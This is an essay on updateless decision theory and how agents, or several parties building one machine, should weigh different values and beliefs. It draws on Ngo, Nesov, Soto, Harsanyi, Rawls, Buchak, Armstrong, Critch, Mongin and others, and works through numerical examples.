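Ngo raised the main objection to the argument in a short LessWrong post. He began with UDT2, a variant of the theory for agents with limited time to think. Suppose you are in a state of knowledge Y and want to maximize a utility function U. You go back to an earlier state of knowledge, X, briefly look for the policy P that would maximize U according to what you expected then, and do whatever P prescribes for Y. The earlier agent knows much less than you and has less time, yet it uses your present utility function. Ngo found this suspicious because it is unclear how you would know what you care about if you went back so far that you didn't know who or where you were.

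Ngo then tried letting the earlier agent work without your utility function. It would choose a policy P(Y, U) that takes your knowledge and your values as inputs, and it would try to serve all the utility functions it might later have. This is the purest form of the aggregation argument. Ngo saw that it requires adding up the utilities of different agents, which has no canonical method. The ancestor with the machines has the same problem.

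Ngo next suggested that the earlier agent could choose a rule for learning values, V, as well as a policy, P. V would map each state of knowledge to a utility function in a way that made the functions comparable, and the agent would look for the pair of P and V that did best. Ngo withdrew this idea in an edit. One reason it fails is that an agent free to choose any V can choose one that gives every outcome a perfect score, and then any policy will do.

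Ngo concluded that you have to go back to an earlier set of preferences, U′, as well as an earlier state of knowledge. U′ includes preferences about how your values should change, and the earlier agent chooses both P and V to maximize it. The earlier agent can therefore tell you to change your utility function. Ngo admitted that this seems odd, but asked whether it is any odder than telling you to change your policy, since your present values came from some process anyway. He thought the change would bring updateless decision theory closer to an ethical theory, but mostly it made him suspicious of the whole idea of going back to an earlier agent and letting it make commitments.

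Ngo's solution gives the ancestor an exchange rate. If U′ gives her possible love of lollipops twice the weight of her possible love of paperclips, she buys the lollipop machine. But this weight comes from the ancestor's own values. An ancestor who thought lollipops were trivial could give the lollipop maximizer no weight and still be updateless. Choosing early therefore keeps a compromise in force if the ancestor already favors one, but it doesn't determine what the compromise should be.

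Ngo later suggested a more concrete picture of how an earlier set of values could stay in force. An agent may consist of several subagents that vote on what to do, and making a commitment means that one of them keeps its vote but stops learning. The harm depends on how often that subagent votes for something stupid. He compares this to trauma, which can leave people obeying rules they learned as children long after they have better options. He thinks these fixed responses can also be useful. For example, someone who gets very angry when mistreated in a certain way is harder to mistreat in that way.

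#### Nesov's reply

Vladimir Nesov, who devised counterfactual mugging, replied that the people who worked on UDT2 assumed an agent's preferences were fixed and separate from its knowledge. On this view, the agent had its utility function from the start, and going back to an earlier state of knowledge preserves it. An agent that updates stops taking account of the branches it has ruled out, so it behaves like an agent that has stopped caring about them. What Ngo calls the present utility function results from that mistake, and a properly updateless agent would ignore it.

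Ngo accepted this as an account of the history, but still thought it misleading to say that agents have a prior and a utility function from the beginning. Nesov agreed that people had usually left out the further complication of an agent that doesn't know its own preferences.

Nesov's answer works well for the agent whose circumstances vary while its values stay the same. For the ancestor and her successors, it defines the problem away, because if only her original preferences count, there is nothing to combine. It also requires preferences that apply everywhere. One writer who thinks an agent's instances should share a fixed definition of values points out that this definition would have to guide decisions even in worlds with different physical laws, while still assigning value to all the other situations the agent could have been in. The writer thinks each requirement is fairly easy to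 meet alone but is "utterly confused" about how to meet both.

#### Soto's reply

Martín Soto argued that you can avoid the problem by treating values as one more thing to observe. You want to maximize a quantity called U, and the things you seem to care about, such as dogs or apples, are only ways to get it. You may learn later that dogs produce a lot of U, or that apples do. You can imagine U as a number you see in the corner of your eye. You then have one utility function throughout, so the usual updateless theory applies unchanged.

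Ngo objected that nobody can observe U, so you need a rule for inferring it from experience, and V was that rule. Soto agreed, but said that once V is chosen, its results can count as observations like any others. The exchange rate between dogs and apples therefore goes into V at the start, and whoever chooses V has to settle the question that Ngo couldn't answer.

Soto didn't think that real agents work this way. He thought it suited rigid, fully formed values better than values that people develop slowly as their concepts change. He also pointed out an unwelcome result: the possibilities in which you care a great deal about something easy to get can dominate your decisions. Suppose dogs and apples cost the same. A dog is certainly worth 5 to you, while an apple has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth 1,000. Apples are then worth 10.99 on average, so you should spend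 everything on apples, even though you are 99% sure that dogs are better.

Ngo gave the lollipop and paperclip example in response to this. Someone who accepts that trade also gives up resources because of a world in which what they want is easy to make, and the trade looks reasonable. Soto replied that the answer depends on the prior, and that anyone who simply maximizes expected value will have to accept every such offer, including one from a world where 1 + 1 = 3. Ngo said he wasn't recommending that people accept them all. If a pain maximizer pointed out that pain is easier to create than pleasure in this world and asked for all your resources, you would be mad to agree.

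The pain maximizer's offer is different. If we replace paperclips and lollipops with pleasure and pain in the earlier figures, the average result is 6 units of each without a deal and 10 of each with the swap. If you count pain as exactly as bad as pleasure is good, both results come to zero, so you gain nothing. If you count pain as twice as bad, the swap takes you from −6 to −10. The paperclip maximizer could gain from its deal because it didn't mind how many lollipops there were.

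This answers only part of Soto's complaint. Expected value gives a good reason to refuse the pain maximizer, but not to refuse a bet on a strange possibility to which your prior assigns significant probability. As Soto says, you could insist that a sensible prior wouldn't include such possibilities, but that moves the difficulty from making choices to forming beliefs.

### Probability as a measure of caring

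Nesov points out that an agent that updates behaves as if it had stopped caring about some branches. This is close to one of several interpretations of probability listed in Dai's *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, in which all possible worlds are real and a world's probability measures how much you care about it. Dai also lists the interpretation that some possible worlds are more real than others, and a world's probability measures how real it is.

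The second interpretation, though it sounds strange, fits the arithmetic because only the product of a probability and a utility affects a choice. In counterfactual mugging, the probability of one half for heads becomes the share of your concern that goes to the heads branch. On this interpretation, seeing the coin land tails tells you which branch you are in but gives you no reason to lower that share, and someone who refuses to pay has stopped caring about the people in the heads branch.

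Some philosophers have used the same idea to defend the Everett interpretation. They argue that an agent who knows that every result will occur has nothing to be uncertain about, but can still care about all her future branches to different degrees. The usual derivation of quantum probabilities from rational choice includes the axiom that it shouldn't matter to the agent how someone carries out a measurement. They admit that this axiom is less obviously true if the weights on branches express how much she cares about them.

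An agent can use weights like these without believing that the other branches exist. It could score its acts by a fixed rule that includes what would have happened on heads, and regard paying as right because paying scores best under that rule. The probabilities in the rule would then no longer describe the agent's beliefs.

In one of Dai's examples, beliefs and values can't be separated at all. You can have an apple, an orange, or a closed box that costs a penny and contains one or the other, depending on a coin toss. An ordinary expected utility maximizer never picks the closed box, because its value is an average of the other two, less a penny, which is always lower than the better of the two. But in Dai's first version of the theory, the utility function scores the histories of all the worlds together. It could therefore favor having an apple in one world and an orange in the other, in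 which case you would pay the penny. One reader pointed out that you could avoid paying by tossing the penny yourself to choose between the apple and the orange.

The LessWrong post *what does probability really mean* reports that many people seem to prefer the caring interpretation to the one about degrees of reality, though its author has reservations. *Probabilities are not the right concept* is more skeptical of probability in general. It points out that a 10% chance of rain tomorrow doesn't refer to any tangible fact about the world, and argues that none of the definitions it considers really works.

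If probabilities do measure caring, the ancestor no longer needs to separate the chance of each successor from the exchange rate between their goods. She makes the same choices whether she gives the two successors equal probability and counts a lollipop as two paperclips, or gives the lollipop maximizer a probability of 2/3 and counts the goods equally. In both cases she cares twice as much about lollipops for the one successor as about paperclips for the other, which is much the same as the preference about her future values that Ngo wanted her to have. But the prior is then no longer a neutral source of weights for the parties. Another ancestor with the same evidence could care about the branches in different proportions and buy a different machine, and neither would be mistaken about the facts.

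## How does this differ from choosing behind a veil of ignorance?

Harsanyi and Rawls asked readers to choose arrangements for a society without knowing which member they would be. Rawls called this condition the veil of ignorance. It resembles the position of the ancestor who must buy a machine before she knows which successor she will become. Harsanyi concluded that people behind the veil would add up everyone's utilities, as in step 3 of the argument for value aggregation, while Rawls concluded that they would reject any such sum.

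### Harsanyi's observer

In *Cardinal Utility in Welfare Economics and in the Theory of Risk-taking* (1953), Harsanyi sketched an observer who judges social arrangements while having an equal chance of being anyone. In a later version, the observer also takes on the tastes of the person whose place they get. Weithman (2025) examines this version in *Avoiding risks behind the veil of ignorance*.

*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk 2025) reduces the argument to two principles. First, the better arrangement is the one a rational and sympathetic observer in this position would prefer. Second, what is better for a person is what the observer would prefer if she were certain to take that person's place. If the observer also maximizes expected utility, the value of an arrangement is the average of her scores for being each person in it.

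To choose between Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff for the two travellers, the observer has to fit both people's scales onto her own. If visiting Cardiff as the traveller would be exactly as good as visiting Amsterdam as the companion, she picks Bangkok. If the companion's trip to Amsterdam would be four times as good, she picks Amsterdam. She therefore needs an exchange rate between the two scales, which she gets from her own preferences about whose life to lead. Ngo concluded much the same about the earlier agent, which could not compare its successors' values without some preferences of its own.

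### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi's other argument, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), needs no observer. It has three premises:

- Each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the axioms of expected utility theory.
- The social ranking of prospects satisfies them too.
- If one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good socially. If it is also better for someone, it is better socially. This is the *ex ante* Pareto principle.

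There are four axioms. Completeness means the ranking covers every pair of prospects. Transitivity means if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. Independence means mixing the same chance of a third prospect into two others doesn't change which is better. Continuity means if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B and another is worse.

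From these premises it follows that the social ranking maximizes a weighted sum of individual utilities, a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … . Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give a proof with fruit. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like coconuts least. Compare two coin tosses:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Opposite luck | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

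Either way, each person has a 50% chance of the fruit they like. Both tosses are therefore equally good for Ann and for Bob, so by the Pareto principle they are equally good socially. Since the social ranking also goes by expected utility, the two tosses must have the same average social score, S. If two coconuts score 0, this gives

S(apple, strawberry) = S(apple, coconut) + S(coconut, strawberry)

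When Bob gets a coconut whatever happens, the social ranking has to follow Ann's, so the first term on the right is a fixed multiple of her utility. Likewise, the second term is a fixed multiple of Bob's, and these two multiples are the weights.

The controversial step is the one from individual to social indifference. Ann and Bob end up equally well off whenever they share the same luck, and unequally well off whenever their luck is opposite. *Impartial Evaluation under Ambiguity* (Bradley 2022) reports critics' objection that the Pareto principle makes the social ranking insensitive to this inequality.

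If you accept the premises, the theorem supports step 3. A chooser who maximizes expected utility and never overrides a unanimous preference must be using some weighted sum. But the theorem doesn't determine the weights, so they need not equal the probabilities of the branches. Harsanyi's original version allowed negative weights, because it required only that society be indifferent whenever everyone is. Bradley notes that assuming impartiality makes the weights equal, provided that we can compare different people's well-being. The theorem also assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, and it can fail when they don't.

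### Is the sum a sum of welfare?

The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that Harsanyi's theorem does not establish utilitarianism, which tells us to maximize total well-being. The utilities in the theorem represent how people rank gambles and need not measure how well off anyone is.

Suppose that we can measure welfare, and that a life with 25 units of it is exactly as good for someone as a coin toss between 0 and 100. The square root of welfare then works as a utility function, since √25 = 5 and the average of √0 and √100 is also 5. If this is true of both Ann and Bob, the theorem with equal weights ranks an outcome where each has 25 units as equal to one where one has 0 and the other has 100. Both outcomes have a total utility of 10, though the second has twice as much welfare. This is prioritarianism, the view that a gain matters more the worse off the person who gets it.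 Gustafsson and Kowalczyk conclude that the theorem links attitudes to risk with attitudes to inequality, since it leads to utilitarianism if people are neutral about risks to their welfare and to prioritarianism if they are cautious.

Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, defends Harsanyi. She thinks that before decision theory, it was probably indeterminate what it meant for one gain in well-being to be twice as large as another. On her view, Harsanyi could therefore choose utility as the measure, and the dispute is about words. But she accepts that he established at most a *weighted* sum. Franz Dietrich's *Welfare vs. Utility* (2025) argues that natural assumptions lead to a different measure of welfare, under which Harsanyi's theorem supports prioritarianism.

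An agent that only wants a consistent way to choose policies can ignore this dispute, but the dispute matters to anyone who cites updateless choice as a reason to maximize total welfare, because the U in the formula is also a decision-theoretic utility.

### Rawls's original position

Rawls imagined people in an "original position" agreeing on principles for their society's main institutions. They don't know their own place in society or the probability of occupying any particular place. The institutions distribute what Rawls called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income. People compare positions by an index of these goods, so they don't have to imagine having someone else's tastes. They use the maximin rule, which picks the option that makes the worst position as good as possible.

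Rawls meant maximin only as a rule of thumb for special conditions, according to Gustafsson and Mogensen (2025) in *Future generations and the evidential veil of ignorance*. One of these conditions is that people care very little about getting more than the minimum they can guarantee themselves. Rawls acknowledged that, under these conditions, someone who assigned equal chances would probably make the same choice. Daskal (2015), in *Original Position Models, Trade-offs and Continuity*, traces a more fundamental disagreement to the continuity axiom. The axiom implies that a small enough risk of the worst outcome is always worth taking for something better, but giving absolute priority to the worst position rules this out.

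The philosopher Lara Buchak takes a position between the two. Her observer has equal chances of being anyone but gives extra weight to the worse possibilities. Nebel (2020), in *Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism and the Veil of Ignorance*, illustrates this with weights of 3/4 for the worse-off of two people and 1/4 for the better-off. The three rules can each favor a different option, as in this invented example:

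| Option | Ann | Bob | Harsanyi: average | Buchak: weighted average | Rawls: worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | **4** |
| Moderate | 3 | 9 | 6 | **4.5** | 3 |
| Unequal | 1 | 12 | **6.5** | 3.75 | 1 |

Stefánsson (2019), in *Ambiguity Aversion behind the Veil of Ignorance*, derives another rule by assuming that people behind the veil have imprecise beliefs about their chances and dislike that imprecision. He suggests that one lesson is that the veil argument can't settle the main disputes about distribution, because its result depends on subtle modelling choices.

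Suppose that Ann and Bob are the two possible successors of one ancestor, who has a probability p of becoming Ann and accepts the numbers in the table as comparable. The unequal option is worth 12 − 11p to her, the moderate one 9 − 6p, and the equal one 4. She therefore chooses the unequal option if p is below 3/5, the moderate one if p is between 3/5 and 5/6, and the equal one if p is above 5/6. Depending on p, she can make the same choice as Harsanyi, Buchak or Rawls without adopting any of their views about fairness.

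### What changes with a prior and a past self

| | Harsanyi's observer | Rawls's original position | Updateless choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being each party | Equal | Withheld | Set by the prior |
| Who chooses | An imagined observer | Imagined parties to a contract | An earlier self, sometimes a real one |
| What they choose | A social arrangement | Principles for institutions | A policy |
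| How they compare parties | The observer's preferences | An index of primary goods | The earlier self's utility function |

Harsanyi's equal chances can look arbitrary when nobody has any evidence about who they will be. Using a real prior answers this objection, because the ancestor can base her probabilities on evidence about her own future. Equal chances can also require a lot of information. Weithman argues that for Buchak's version to answer Rawls's question, people behind the veil would have to know how many people each set of principles would put in each social class, and he doubts that anyone could know this for every set.

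But Harsanyi used equal chances to express the idea that everyone counts equally, not as a forecast, and the prior has no such purpose. A successor with a probability of 10% gets a tenth of the weight, however much is at stake for them. This seems reasonable if only one of the possible successors will ever exist. When all the parties exist at once, as citizens do, it is hard to see why one of them should count for less because an earlier person thought herself unlikely to become that one.

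The ancestor is a real past self, so she may actually have made a plan, whereas nobody has ever chosen from behind Harsanyi's or Rawls's veil. But she knows what she values, which is the sort of knowledge the veil is meant to hide, and that knowledge can bias her against one of her successors.

Rawls's parties choose principles for institutions and assume that everyone will comply with them. An updateless agent chooses a policy that covers only its own acts, so the theory doesn't guarantee compliance once the parties are different people. *The Harsanyi-Rawls debate* argues that Rawls's principle gives people a better incentive to keep cooperating after the veil lifts. A weighted sum doesn't give the same protection to a party that does badly.

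Unlike a single distribution, a policy can make a party lose in one branch and gain in another. This affects Rawls's best-known objection to utilitarianism, that it ignores the separateness of persons. Weithman quotes Rawls's complaint that utilitarianism applies "the principle of rational choice for one man" to society as a whole. I may reasonably accept pain today to avoid worse pain tomorrow, since I am the one who benefits, but it doesn't follow that you should suffer for my benefit.

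The objection has little force in counterfactual mugging, because the same person pays on tails and collects on heads. It is also weaker for the lollipop and paperclip swap, where each agent loses something in one world but gains more in the other. Someone could still object that this gain is in a world that isn't real.

Rawls's objection again applies in full when the weighted sum sacrifices one party to another, as it did the lollipop maximizer when a lollipop was worth only a tenth of a paperclip. If anything, the objection is stronger against the updateless argument than against Harsanyi's, because the updateless argument extends a theory of rational choice for one agent to several. Whether the objection applies to an ancestor and her successors depends on whether they count as one person, and choosing early doesn't settle that.

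### Who counts behind the veil?

Harsanyi, Rawls and Buchak all consider a fixed number of people. As Stefánsson points out, maximizing average welfare and maximizing total welfare then lead to the same choices. They can lead to different choices when the number of people depends on which possibility is real.

*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) shows this with a variant of the Sleeping Beauty problem, a standard puzzle about what to believe when you don't know how many copies of you there are. Someone tosses a fair coin and creates one copy of an agent on heads and two on tails, in identical rooms. Each copy can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. Since the copies are identical, they all make the same choice.

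If the copies care about their total winnings, the policy of buying is worth

½ × 2(1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = 1 − 1.5x

so they should pay up to £2/3. If they care about average winnings per copy, it is worth

½ × (1 − x) + ½ × (−x) = ½ − x

so they should pay up to £1/2. At a price of 60p, buying gains 10p by the first formula and loses 10p by the second. The prior and the available policies are the same in both cases, and the only difference is how the copies count themselves.

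A further problem with averaging is that the highest acceptable price depends on who else is included. If one bystander who is not offered a coupon also counts, the price rises to about 57p. With ten bystanders it is about 65p, and as the number grows it approaches two-thirds of a pound.

Selfish copies face the same difficulty. Suppose the two possible copies are Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, and each is equally likely to be the one created on heads. If Sleeping Beauty cares only about her own body, she ignores the case where Snow White exists alone. Buying is then worth ¼ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) to her, so she should pay up to 2/3. If she identifies with whichever copy exists on heads, she should pay only up to 1/2. Armstrong raises the possibility of a Rawlsian veil, but finds it unclear whether a veil could hide from you whether you exist.

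In the original story, Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes once on heads or twice on tails, with no memory of any earlier waking. Her Sunday self can commit her to a price. The newly created copies have no Sunday self to do this, so Armstrong adds the principle that two problems with the same agents, choices, consequences and probabilities should get the same answer, however they came about. He supports this by imagining that the copies have forgotten their past and someone offers to restore their memories for a price. They would have no reason to pay, since nothing they remembered would affect the decision.

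An imagined past self therefore works as well as a real one for identical copies with a common goal. Armstrong, who calls his theory the anthropic version of updateless decision theory, doesn't extend this to everyone. His principle of commitment makes an exception for future selves with different preferences. He also says that different agents who cooperate may disagree about who should get most of the gains, so the theory is incomplete without a fair or agreed way of dividing them.

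### Future generations

The number of people also varies in decisions about future generations. Gustafsson and Mogensen consider a first generation that can either save for its descendants, making them much better off than itself, or save nothing and have no descendants. Suppose its members choose a principle behind a veil and believe that their choice *causes* the principle to take effect. The later generation's existence then depends on their choice, but their own existence does not, so they can work out that they are the first generation. If they are self-interested, they will save nothing.

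Gustafsson and Mogensen propose an evidential veil instead. The people behind it treat their choice only as evidence of which principles govern their society. They follow evidential decision theory, so they choose the principle they would be happiest to learn they had chosen. If they choose saving, they may turn out to be among the well-off descendants. Choosing saving is good news even if they know they all belong to one generation, because they assume that everyone complies with the chosen principles, so earlier generations have saved for them. This reasoning resembles the case for cooperation between identical programs in the prisoner's dilemma.

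The evidential veil still doesn't settle how to count people who might never exist. In one of Gustafsson and Mogensen's examples, not saving gives the first generation a well-being of 5. Saving reduces this to 1 and creates a 50% chance of a second, equally large generation with a well-being of 13.

| What counts equally | Value of saving | Value of not saving |
|---|---|---|
| Each generation that might exist | (1 + 13)/2 = 7 | 5 |
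| Each place someone might occupy | (1 + 13 + 1)/3 = 5 | 5 |
| Each result of the chance event, then each generation that exists | ½ × (1 + 13)/2 + ½ × 1 = 4 | 5 |

Gustafsson and Mogensen choose between these methods by testing them on a series of decisions. Suppose the first generation can take a gamble that gives it 1 or 17 with equal probability and leads to no second generation. The alternative gives it 18 half the time. Otherwise, it can either accept 2 or create a second generation and raise the average to 3.

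Someone who counts each place equally will favor creating the second generation if that choice comes up. Anticipating this, they value the alternative at 24/3 = 8, compared with 9 for the gamble, and take the gamble. The result is 1 or 17, when another plan would have given the same people 2 or 18. Counting each possible generation equally fails in a similar example. The remaining method avoids the mistake because it puts the alternative's value at ½ × 3 + ½ × 18 = 10.5, more than the gamble's 9. This method amounts to maximizing the expected average well-being of the people who exist, and the copies who would pay only £1/2 for the coupon choose the same way.

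This gives people a reason to use the average if they are self-interested and take their own existence for granted. An earlier self need not meet those conditions. If she cares about the total, she can plan consistently by maximizing the expected total, and then the test gives her no reason to change. Gustafsson and Mogensen also accept that the familiar moral objections to maximizing average well-being may still count against their contractualist framework as a whole, even though people behind the veil would have no reason to consider those objections.

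## What changes when the parties hold different beliefs?

The argument for value aggregation and Harsanyi's theorem both rely on a single set of probabilities. But two people deciding in advance how to share something may well disagree about what is likely to happen, as well as about what they want.

In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), the AI researcher Andrew Critch worked out what a Pareto optimal policy must look like when the parties hold different beliefs. He imagines two players, who could be people, companies or states, building one machine to act for both.

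### Two players and one machine

At each step the machine observes something and then acts, and its policy can depend on everything it has seen and done so far. The players agree on which observations and actions are possible, but each has their own probabilities for how the world works and their own utility function. They choose the policy together before the machine starts.

Critch also assumes that the machine can randomize at the start, following one policy throughout with probability p and another policy otherwise. He further assumes that the players still disagree even though each knows what the other believes, knows that the other knows this, and so on. Critch calls this last assumption critical, because people who are bargaining would normally adjust their beliefs on learning that the other side thinks differently.

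Suppose Alice and Bob will divide a cake tomorrow, after the machine has detected whether it is raining. Alice thinks rain is 90% likely and Bob thinks it is 10% likely. Each values cake in proportion to the amount, with a whole cake worth 1. Four policies never cut the cake or toss a coin.

| Policy | Alice expects | Bob expects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cake whatever the weather | 1 | 0 |
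| Bob gets the cake whatever the weather | 0 | 1 |
| Alice gets it if it rains, Bob if it is dry | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Bob gets it if it rains, Alice if it is dry | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Cutting the cake in half gives each of them 0.5, so both prefer the policy in the third row.

### Why Pareto optimal policies maximize a weighted sum

We can draw each policy as a point on a graph, with Alice's expected utility on the horizontal axis and Bob's on the vertical axis. If the machine randomizes between two policies, the result lies on the line segment between their points. The achievable points therefore form a convex set, meaning a set that contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. In the cake example, the set is a four-sided figure whose corners are the points for the four rows of the table.

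Now take any Pareto optimal policy. No achievable point lies above and to the right of it. The region above and to the right is also convex, and a straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap. This line passes through the policy's own point, and every achievable point lies on it or below it. The line has the equation w₁x + w₂y = c. Neither weight is negative, because moving up or to the right never takes you back below the line. The policy therefore maximizes

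w₁ · E₁[U₁; π] + w₂ · E₂[U₂; π]

where E₁ is an average taken with Alice's probabilities and E₂ is an average taken with Bob's. Conversely, any policy that maximizes such a sum with both weights above zero is Pareto optimal. Giving Alice the cake on rain and Bob the cake otherwise is the best policy whenever Alice has between 10% and 90% of the total weight.

As with Harsanyi's theorem, the argument doesn't determine the weights, so the players still have to bargain over them. Critch points out that each player may gain by misreporting their beliefs or how well they could do alone.

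### How the weights change

This sum differs from the one in the original argument only because each expectation uses a different person's probabilities. To see what follows, split it up by observation, as we did for the walker with the umbrella:

Σₒ [ w₁P₁(o) · E₁(U₁ | o, π(o)) + w₂P₂(o) · E₂(U₂ | o, π(o)) ]

Each observation o has its own term, so the machine can maximize the terms one at a time. After seeing o, it chooses the act that maximizes the expression in brackets. Alice's weight is now w₁P₁(o), which is her original weight multiplied by the probability she assigned to o. Bob's weight changes in the same way.

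Critch proves the same result for any number of steps by working backward from the last one. At each step, the machine multiplies each player's original weight by the probability that player gave to the observations so far, given the machine's actions. It also uses each player's updated beliefs to judge how well an act would serve that player.

Alice and Bob each start with a weight of 1/2. If it rains, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Giving Alice a share x of the cake and Bob the rest then scores 0.45x + 0.05(1 − x), which is highest when Alice gets the whole cake. If it is dry, the weights are reversed and Bob gets the whole cake. Each expects 0.9 of a cake.

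Small disagreements can have large effects if repeated. Suppose the machine records the weather every day for a year, and Alice gives each day a 60% chance of rain while Bob gives it 50%. If it rains on 60% of the days, Alice ends the year with more than 1,500 times Bob's weight.

A machine that kept the weights fixed after each observation would miss such deals. In the cake example it could still reach the right policy by luck, because with equal weights and utilities proportional to cake, every division scores 0.5 and the choice is arbitrary. Critch's version of the example rules this out by making half a cake worth 20 and a whole one 30. Each player then values the bet at 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for an even split. With fixed weights, the machine will give Alice the whole cake only if she has at least 2/3 of the weight, and will give it to Bob only if she has at most 1/3. No fixed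 weights meet both conditions, so at least one player always expects 20 or less.

If Alice and Bob have the same beliefs, they give the same probability to every observation. Each observation then multiplies both weights by the same number, so their ratio never changes and the machine can maximize a fixed weighted sum, as in Harsanyi's theorem.

### A bet that looks like learning

After rain, the weights of 0.45 and 0.05 are in the ratio 9 to 1. A Bayesian would get the same ratio by starting with even odds on whether the machine is really Alice's or Bob's, and treating the rain as evidence. Critch uses this similarity in his proof by adding an imaginary coin to the problem. The coin determines whether Alice or Bob is right, both about how the world works and about which utility function to maximize. The machine never sees the coin, but its observations provide evidence about how the coin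 landed. A policy that is optimal in this imaginary problem is Pareto optimal in the real one.

Alice and Bob have made a bet. There is no actual coin, and rain has no bearing on whose wishes matter more. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives the example of two people who bet $100 on whether Michael Jackson was born in 1958 or 1959. His birth year affects none of their other decisions, but whoever holds the money has to look it up.

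Critch suggests that the imaginary coin might describe how some people experience morality. Someone torn between several outlooks, each combining beliefs about the world with values, might shift toward the values of whichever outlook predicted events best. To them, this could feel like finding the answer to a moral question. Soto's suggestion that we treat our values as something to observe has a similar structure. Critch notes that people often consider it a mistake to mix facts and values like this.

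The arrangement resembles updateless choice because the players fix the policy beforehand and the loser gets nothing afterwards. Once it has rained, Alice and Bob agree about the weather. In Critch's version, the machine would cut the cake in half if it went back to equal weights at that point. Instead it gives Bob nothing, because he accepted that outcome as part of a policy he expected to gain from. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the parties still uphold them after the bets are settled.

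However, Critch's theorem doesn't cover counterfactual mugging, because its proof requires a separate term for each observation. Critch's list of unsolved cases includes machines that someone might copy or simulate.

### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Alice and Bob together expect 1.8 cakes, but there is only one. If they used the same probability of rain, whatever it was, their expected shares would add up to 1. They can't both be right about the weather, and the extra 0.8 comes entirely from their disagreement.

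Philippe Mongin called this kind of agreement spurious unanimity. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin 2015) describes a poor country that could have a bridge to a fast-growing neighbor at no cost. Some of its people want the bridge because they think it will end a way of life they consider backward. The others want it because they love that way of life and think the bridge will add a little convenience without changing it. Mongin argues that an international organization shouldn't treat their agreement as a reason to build the bridge.

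Mongin argues that a preference doesn't justify anything by itself. An outside observer who wants to respect people's preferences has to look at their reasons, and here those reasons conflict. He concludes only that the agreement gives the observer no reason to favor the bridge, not that the bridge is a bad idea.

Unanimity of this kind can be harmful. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, describe two gentlemen about to fight a duel. Each values winning at 1, calling off the duel at 0 and dying at −5, and each is at least 85% sure that he will win. Both therefore prefer to fight. But one of them will win and the other will die, so under any shared belief their expected utilities add up to −4.

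*Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) gives a political example. Supporters and opponents of an amendment may all vote to adopt a two-thirds rule because each side thinks it has more than two-thirds of the voters.

This is a problem for step 5 of the aggregation argument, which relies on each party having been able to accept the policy in advance. That is a weaker justification if they would have accepted it only because at least one of them was wrong. This doesn't refute Critch's theorem, which describes what two people could agree to, and people may be entitled to bet their own cake. The assumption that the players keep disagreeing also becomes more important. If Bob is confident because he has seen a forecast that Alice hasn't, she would do better to find out what it said than to bet against him. Critch suggests that she might give up some of her weight in exchange for the information.

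An ancestor who chooses for her successors avoids the problem because she scores all of them by her own prior. People who never shared a prior have no such easy solution. If each uses their own probabilities, the policy will include bets like the one on the cake. If someone imposes a single set of probabilities on them, they may all prefer a different policy.

### Which agreements should count?

Economists face the same choice when they try to define a planner who acts for a whole society. With Critch's numbers, a planner who weights Alice and Bob equally gives the bet a total value of 30 and the even split a total of 40, whatever probability she assigns to rain. She therefore cuts the cake in half, although both Alice and Bob prefer the bet. If she must always follow unanimous preferences and maximize expected utility with a single set of beliefs, she generally has to ignore somebody.

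In *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, Nakamura (2025) shows that even slight disagreement in beliefs can force the planner to give someone zero weight. He allows people to consider many probability distributions and to find some more plausible than others. If their tastes are diverse enough, the planner has to give someone zero weight unless there is a distribution that all of them find most plausible. People can have very similar beliefs without sharing such a distribution.

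One response is to keep the Pareto principle and give up the planner's rationality. Pivato and Tchouante-Ngamo report that the economist Yves Sprumont has taken this approach, under which society no longer maximizes expected utility. The more common response is to limit the kinds of unanimity that the planner must respect.

#### Agreement about probabilities

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler require society to follow a unanimous judgment only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. The requirement covers a bet on a fair coin but not the duel or the cake bet. They prove that society's utility function must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, and its probabilities a weighted sum of individual probabilities. A planner who gave Alice's and Bob's beliefs equal weight would put the chance of rain at 50%.

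But people can agree on a probability and still all be wrong, as Mongin had already shown with an urn of mostly black balls. Suppose that one ball in a hundred is white. Two people each draw a ball in private and put it back, and an observer asks them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. Someone who drew a white ball will say 1%, because the total is even only if the other person drew one too. If both say 1%, the observer can work out that both drew white balls. The total is then two, so the event they both consider very unlikely is certain, but averaging their answers still gives 1%.

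Pivato and Tchouante-Ngamo raise a similar objection to the condition used by Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler. They also think the condition combines two questions that need separate answers: how to weigh people's interests, which is an ethical question, and what to believe, which is a question about evidence.

Pivato and Tchouante-Ngamo instead use events whose probabilities hardly depend on anyone's opinions. For example, people who disagree about tomorrow's temperature should still agree almost exactly that its tenth decimal place has a one in ten chance of being a 7. They apply the Pareto principle only to preferences about gambles on such events, in the limit as the differences in probability vanish. They prove that society's utility function must still be a weighted sum of individual utility functions, and their condition doesn't restrict society's beliefs. The argument for adding up utilities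 therefore doesn't depend on endorsing bets like Alice and Bob's.

#### Beliefs that everyone could share

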